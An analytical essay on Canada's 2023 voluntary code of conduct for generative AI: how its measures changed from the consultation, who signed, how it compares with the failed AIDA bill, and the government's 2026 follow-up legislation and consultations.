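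Oversight can mean that a person approves a decision before it takes effect, whereas monitoring may only reveal the damage afterwards. Monitoring is the realistic choice for a chatbot with millions of users, because nobody can read every answer, but a person could easily review the rejections made by a system that sorts job applications. The elements paper did not specify which kind of oversight it meant, so ISED could have clarified the measure instead of replacing it. In the 2025 guide, ISED brought back a "human in the loop" as advice to managers, but that person's task is to monitor, update and maintain the system, not to approve its decisions.

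The measure on reporting harm became more specific. The elements paper gave an incident database as an example, and the code makes it a commitment for developers, though they now update their systems "as needed" rather than routinely. They do not have to show the database to the government or the public. Baldridge and Sandhu also wanted defined procedures for recourse and redress. Under the code, people harmed by a system may have a way to report the harm, but the company does not commit to doing anything for them in response.

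### Validity and robustness

A system is valid if it works as intended, and robust if it still does so in unusual or difficult conditions. Small firms' difficulties with adversarial testing, or red-teaming, came up in the consultation, and some participants told ISED that lower-risk applications did not need it. ISED nonetheless made it a separate measure for every developer of an advanced generative system, regardless of the developer's size or whether the public can use the system. The only relief for small firms is the code's narrower scope, which excludes simple tools.

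Red-teaming is used to find the worst a model can do, and benchmarking complements it by measuring how well the model usually performs. However, ISED did not specify which "recognized standards" developers should use.

The elements paper had also called on all three roles to protect their systems against attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious material in the training data to change how a model behaves. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted cybersecurity measures "based on risk assessments", and under the code, companies assess the risk first and then respond in proportion. ISED exempted managers of internal systems from this measure. The exemption is strange, because an assistant connected to a company's confidential files is an attractive target, and the Chamber had warned about insider threats.

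### Accountability

Accountability means that a company knows who is responsible for what and has someone check its work. The Chamber had asked companies to share information on vulnerabilities and best practices, in confidence, with trusted people in government, industry, civil society and academia. The adopted measure on information sharing is narrower and mentions only firms in complementary roles. The Chamber also wanted companies to promote user education. Baldridge and Sandhu complained that the code had no provisions for this. None of the 18 measures covers it, but signatories make a general commitment to support public awareness and education on AI.

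The biggest change under this heading concerns audits. The Government of Canada had proposed "multiple lines of defence", meaning several separate checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Its example was internal and independent audits, before and after launch, by developers, deployers and operators. Hemmadi reported at the time that some of the American commitments went further, including on independent testing before launch. Canada's proposal did include independent audits before launch, so the gap was smaller than this suggests. However, an auditor may examine a company's procedures without testing its model.

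Under the code, only developers of public systems need third-party audits, and only before release. One participant had told ISED that smaller firms could not implement multiple lines of defence and that lower-risk systems did not need them. Others warned that investors might hold it against small companies if the code, though voluntary, looked impractical for them. The change only partly fits these comments, because it exempts a large bank with an internal system but not a ten-person start-up that releases a general-purpose chatbot.

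Dropping the post-launch audits was a greater loss, because companies keep changing their systems and users keep finding new ways to misuse them. The code does not specify whether a major update counts as a new release, who qualifies as an auditor, or whether anyone outside the company may see the results. The remaining checks after launch are the manager's monitoring and the developer's incident database, which the companies run themselves. Baldridge and Sandhu wanted large companies to have a duty to help smaller ones, which might have allowed the code to keep the later audits without pricing out start-ups.

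## Whether a voluntary code could serve as a bridge to AIDA

In its FAQ, ISED described the code as "a bridge to regulations under AIDA", a set of guidelines that firms could follow while Parliament finished its work. A year later, officials still called it a "critical bridge" in ISED's briefing note for the minister, *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The code could serve as a bridge only if companies signed it and kept their promises, its measures resembled the duties in the later law, and Parliament passed that law.

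### What a signature commits an organization to

An organization that signs the code commits to adopting the measures that apply to its role. ISED added general commitments for every signatory, such as contributing to technical standards and developing AI in a way that drives "inclusive and sustainable growth". Hemmadi (2023) pointed out in *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI* that the growth commitment was not in the elements paper. Technology executives had complained that Ottawa paid too little attention to the benefits of AI.

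The code sets no deadline for carrying out its measures. Signatories do not have to report on their progress, nobody is responsible for checking it, and there is no penalty for doing nothing, not even removal from the list. The closest thing to an outside check is the third-party audit of public systems, which the developer arranges itself. The law firm MLT Aikins notes in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* that the code creates no new legal obligations.

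A signature can still have some commercial value. MLT Aikins suggests that companies buying AI products check whether a vendor has signed, and use the code to assess vendors that haven't. Buyers could make the measures enforceable by writing them into contracts. Checking the list of signatories alone would show only that a vendor was willing to sign, which is weak evidence about the vendor because signing is free.

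### Who signed

A dozen organizations had signed by the launch, according to iNFOnews' *Ottawa rolls out voluntary code of conduct for AI*, a Canadian Press story. They included Cohere, BlackBerry, Telus and the software company OpenText, whose chief executive, Mark Barrenechea, said the code would "help accelerate innovation and citizen adoption". The Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for more than 150 growing technology firms, also signed. Earlier that month it had asked the government to issue regulations quickly once AIDA passed, and to recognize standards set by industry. Its signature does not seem to cover its members, since two of them, Ada and Coveo, signed separately.

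Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, Canada's largest technology company, refused to support the code. "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders," he wrote. He proposed letting other countries regulate while Canada invited people to come and build. He also called the code "another case of EFRAID", an acronym the AI researcher Yann LeCun had coined to mock fears of human extinction. Lütke's objection to referees applies more to AIDA than to the code, which no regulator enforces.

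Other critics thought the code was too weak. In an open letter published two days before the launch, 45 organizations and academics compared it to "a statement of principles" and complained that it left privacy out of the assessment of fairness. The best argument for having a code was probably that so little regulation was in force. On the day of the launch, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher in Montréal, told the Canadian Press that there was "basically zero AI regulation that's actually in effect right now".

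Eight organizations joined the first 22 in May 2024, bringing the official count to 30, according to the Government of Canada's *Eight organizations to join Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* (2024). Ten more signed that November, according to the government's *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct* (2024). Another ministerial briefing note, ISED's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), put the total at 46 in June 2026, only six more than 19 months earlier.

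About ten of the 46 signatories are not ordinary companies. They include three AI research institutes, a homework-help charity and the Council of Canadian Innovators. These organizations may use generative AI, but few are likely to release a general-purpose system to the public, which carries the most commitments under the code.

Only about 12 organizations, including Cohere, Telus, Mastercard and the Vector Institute, appear on both the list of signatories and the list of consultation participants. Most signatories therefore accepted a text they had no recorded part in shaping. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation but are not on the list of signatories. The companies behind ISED's examples of systems the code should cover, including ChatGPT and Llama, are on neither list.

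This was a large gap in the code as a bridge to AIDA, though the White House's voluntary commitments may have given Canadians some protection. Fifteen firms had agreed to those commitments by the time the Canadian code launched, and the largest of them sell much the same products in both countries. But Cohere signed both documents, so the American commitments did not prevent firms from signing the Canadian code.

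### Whether signatories comply

Official updates on the code give the number of signatories but not what any of them has done. In the 2024 briefing note, officials called the steady growth in numbers "a testament" to firms' commitment to responsible AI, treating signing as if it were compliance. The two news releases from that year quote seven executives of new signatories. All seven praise the code or responsible AI, but none names a measure their organization has adopted.

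Some signatories surely do much of what they promised, because large companies already had reasons to test their systems and train their staff. That also makes it hard to know what the code changed. In its 2026 discussion paper on transparency, ISED describes developers that publish documentation on their models and watermark their output. One of its examples is SynthID, which belongs to Google, a company that never signed the code.

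Developers that signed the code can keep their incident databases private, although incident records should have been the easiest place to see any effect of the code. ISED wrote in the same paper that there was "limited visibility into serious AI incidents and how AI companies respond".

### How closely the code matched the planned law

The code has the same six principles as AIDA's companion document, including accountability and transparency, and officials cited this in the 2024 briefing note as a sign of alignment. The shared principles are weak evidence of alignment, because almost any law on AI would aim for safety and fairness, and the companion document was not the law. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called it an "information and marketing document" that failed to answer the fundamental criticisms of the bill.

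ISED said in the FAQ that AIDA's regulations for general-purpose systems would "address similar issues". But when Champagne announced the code, the bill had no separate duties for such systems. The day before, he had told the House of Commons industry committee that the government was considering amendments. He outlined them in a letter on 3 October. According to Gowling WLG's *Details on proposed amendments*, they included duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots and a way for Canadians to identify AI-generated content. The committee did not receive the full text until 28 November, so for the code's first two months, companies could not read the duties it was supposed to lead to.

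In the November text, ISED finally proposed a list of high-impact uses: employment decisions, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. General-purpose systems had their own duties, which the table compares with the code.

| Subject | Code | Proposed AIDA duties for general-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|
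| Reducing harm and biased output | Developers | Whoever first releases the system, and managers; both must test whether their safeguards work |
| Third-party checks | Audits before release, for public systems | An assessment of compliance before release, for all systems |
| Detecting AI output | A reliable and free method for public systems, starting with audio-visual content | "Best efforts" to make text, images, audio and video identifiable, for all systems |
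| Labelling AI that could pass for human | Managers of advanced generative systems | Managers of almost any AI system |
| Information for users | Capabilities, limitations and types of training data, for public systems | Capabilities, limitations and risks, for all systems |
| Serious incidents | Managers inform the developer or restrict use; developers keep a database | Managers suspend the system and report to the AI and Data Commissioner |
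| Red-teaming and benchmarking | Developers | Not mentioned, though regulations could have added them |

The subjects overlap enough to make ISED's claim about "similar issues" accurate. A developer that followed the code would have had a good start on complying with AIDA, and in a few areas, such as red-teaming, would have done more than the amendments required.

Managers would have been much less prepared for AIDA. For a bank with an internal assistant built on another firm's model, the amendments would have added duties to reduce the risk of biased output, test the assistant's safeguards and have people oversee it. If the bank had reason to believe that the supplier had not fulfilled its duties, it would have had to make sure that someone did.

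The amendments also defined when an update counts as a new release, which the code does not define. A system would have counted as new, and needed another third-party assessment, if a change created different risks or could make the existing safeguards less effective. If the Commissioner had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, the Commissioner could have entered a company's premises, copied data and tested its systems.

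ISED had hoped for a smooth transition from the code to the law, but Cohere's submission to the committee in March 2024 suggests a more difficult one. Cohere, one of the code's most prominent supporters, was in favour of a law but asked Parliament to narrow two of the code's main measures before they became law. It said that making the developer of an underlying model provide free detection software would be "commercially unreasonable". It also wanted to limit third-party assessments to systems that pose significant risks, because the assessments are expensive and few experts can do them. These requests didn't necessarily contradict Cohere's commitment to the code, since the code's versions of these measures apply only to public systems and Cohere sells to businesses.

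### How the law failed to arrive

Bill C-27 passed second reading, the House's vote on its general principle, in April 2023. The industry committee began its review the day before the code's launch and was still studying the bill in November 2024. In January 2025 the government prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished bills with it. According to MLT Aikins, any further attempt at an AI law would have to start with a new bill.

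There is little sign that the code reduced the pressure on the government to legislate, as voluntary codes can. In the letter accompanying the November amendments, Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now". He warned that failure to pass it would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years", and that expectations would be hard to change once the technology had spread through society. AI has since spread quickly. According to Statistics Canada figures cited in ISED's 2026 paper, 19.2 per cent of Canadian companies had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, triple the proportion in 2024.

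In September 2023, ISED could not have foreseen the prorogation, but it could have allowed for the possibility that the bill would fail or take much longer than planned. The code has no expiry date, no review date, and no stronger commitments that take effect if the law is late. ISED could have asked signatories, for example, to start reporting publicly on their progress if AIDA was not in force by 2026. Companies that expected the law to arrive on time would have had little reason to refuse. Instead, the code continued, with a link to an FAQ that describes AIDA as "still being considered by Parliament".

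### What the government is doing instead

The government launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a programme to certify trustworthy AI systems, but no general AI statute. *Canada's National AI Strategy*, an analysis by the law firm Fasken, describes the signal to business as "no near-term return to AIDA". Fasken expects obligations to come from narrower sources, such as privacy and online safety laws, and thinks this lets organizations design their safeguards around how they use AI. That is an advantage for careful companies, though careless ones have the same freedom.

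Two bills from 2026 address some of the same issues. Bill C-36 takes up the privacy side of C-27 and would require more openness about how automated systems use personal information to make significant decisions. Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, is closer to the code. The government introduced it on 10 June, and it would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). ISED describes rules against chatbots that deceptively pose as humans or licensed professionals, encourage emotional dependency, or promote self-harm or violence.

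C-34 would also make social media companies label synthetic images and recordings that people could mistake for real ones. It would not place that duty on the developers whose systems generate the content, although they are the ones who promised a detection method under the code. ISED and Fasken do not mention anything like the code's measures on training data, bias testing or audits before release in their descriptions of the bill.

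The bill has not become law either. The House debated it in October, and it then went to the heritage committee. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. Critics of AIDA had made a similar complaint three years earlier. Geist repeated the criticism when he testified before the committee, on the same day that the minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill there (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill was still at this stage on 5 December, when *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian blog MediaPolicy.ca, described it as ready for changes.

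The government has consulted again on most of what the code covers. The Government of Canada (2026) held a consultation on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September, and this time announced it on the first day. Four of the five topics correspond to measures in the code: detecting AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with AI, publishing information about systems, and tracking serious incidents. The fifth is AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

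One of ISED's case studies for the consultation shows what AIDA might have done. In May 2026 a Toronto man negotiated by text message with "Quinn", a car dealership's chatbot that never identified itself as one. Quinn offered him $27,162.79 for his car. The dealership withdrew the offer, said it would pay $20,000 at most, and honoured the original price only after the man went to the media. The code's labelling measure did not apply because no car dealership has signed the code. The 2023 amendments to AIDA would have legally required the dealership to make sure that Quinn identified itself as an AI system. C-34 might not cover the case, since it applies only to some chatbots.

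The government may still decide against a broad labelling rule. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* argues for a proportionate, risk-based approach instead of a label on every use of AI, and ISED worries that people will stop noticing labels if they see too many. In the discussion paper, officials call the code "voluntary and not enforceable" but do not commit the government to replacing it with binding rules. They asked for comment on options that include "guidance and codes of conduct".
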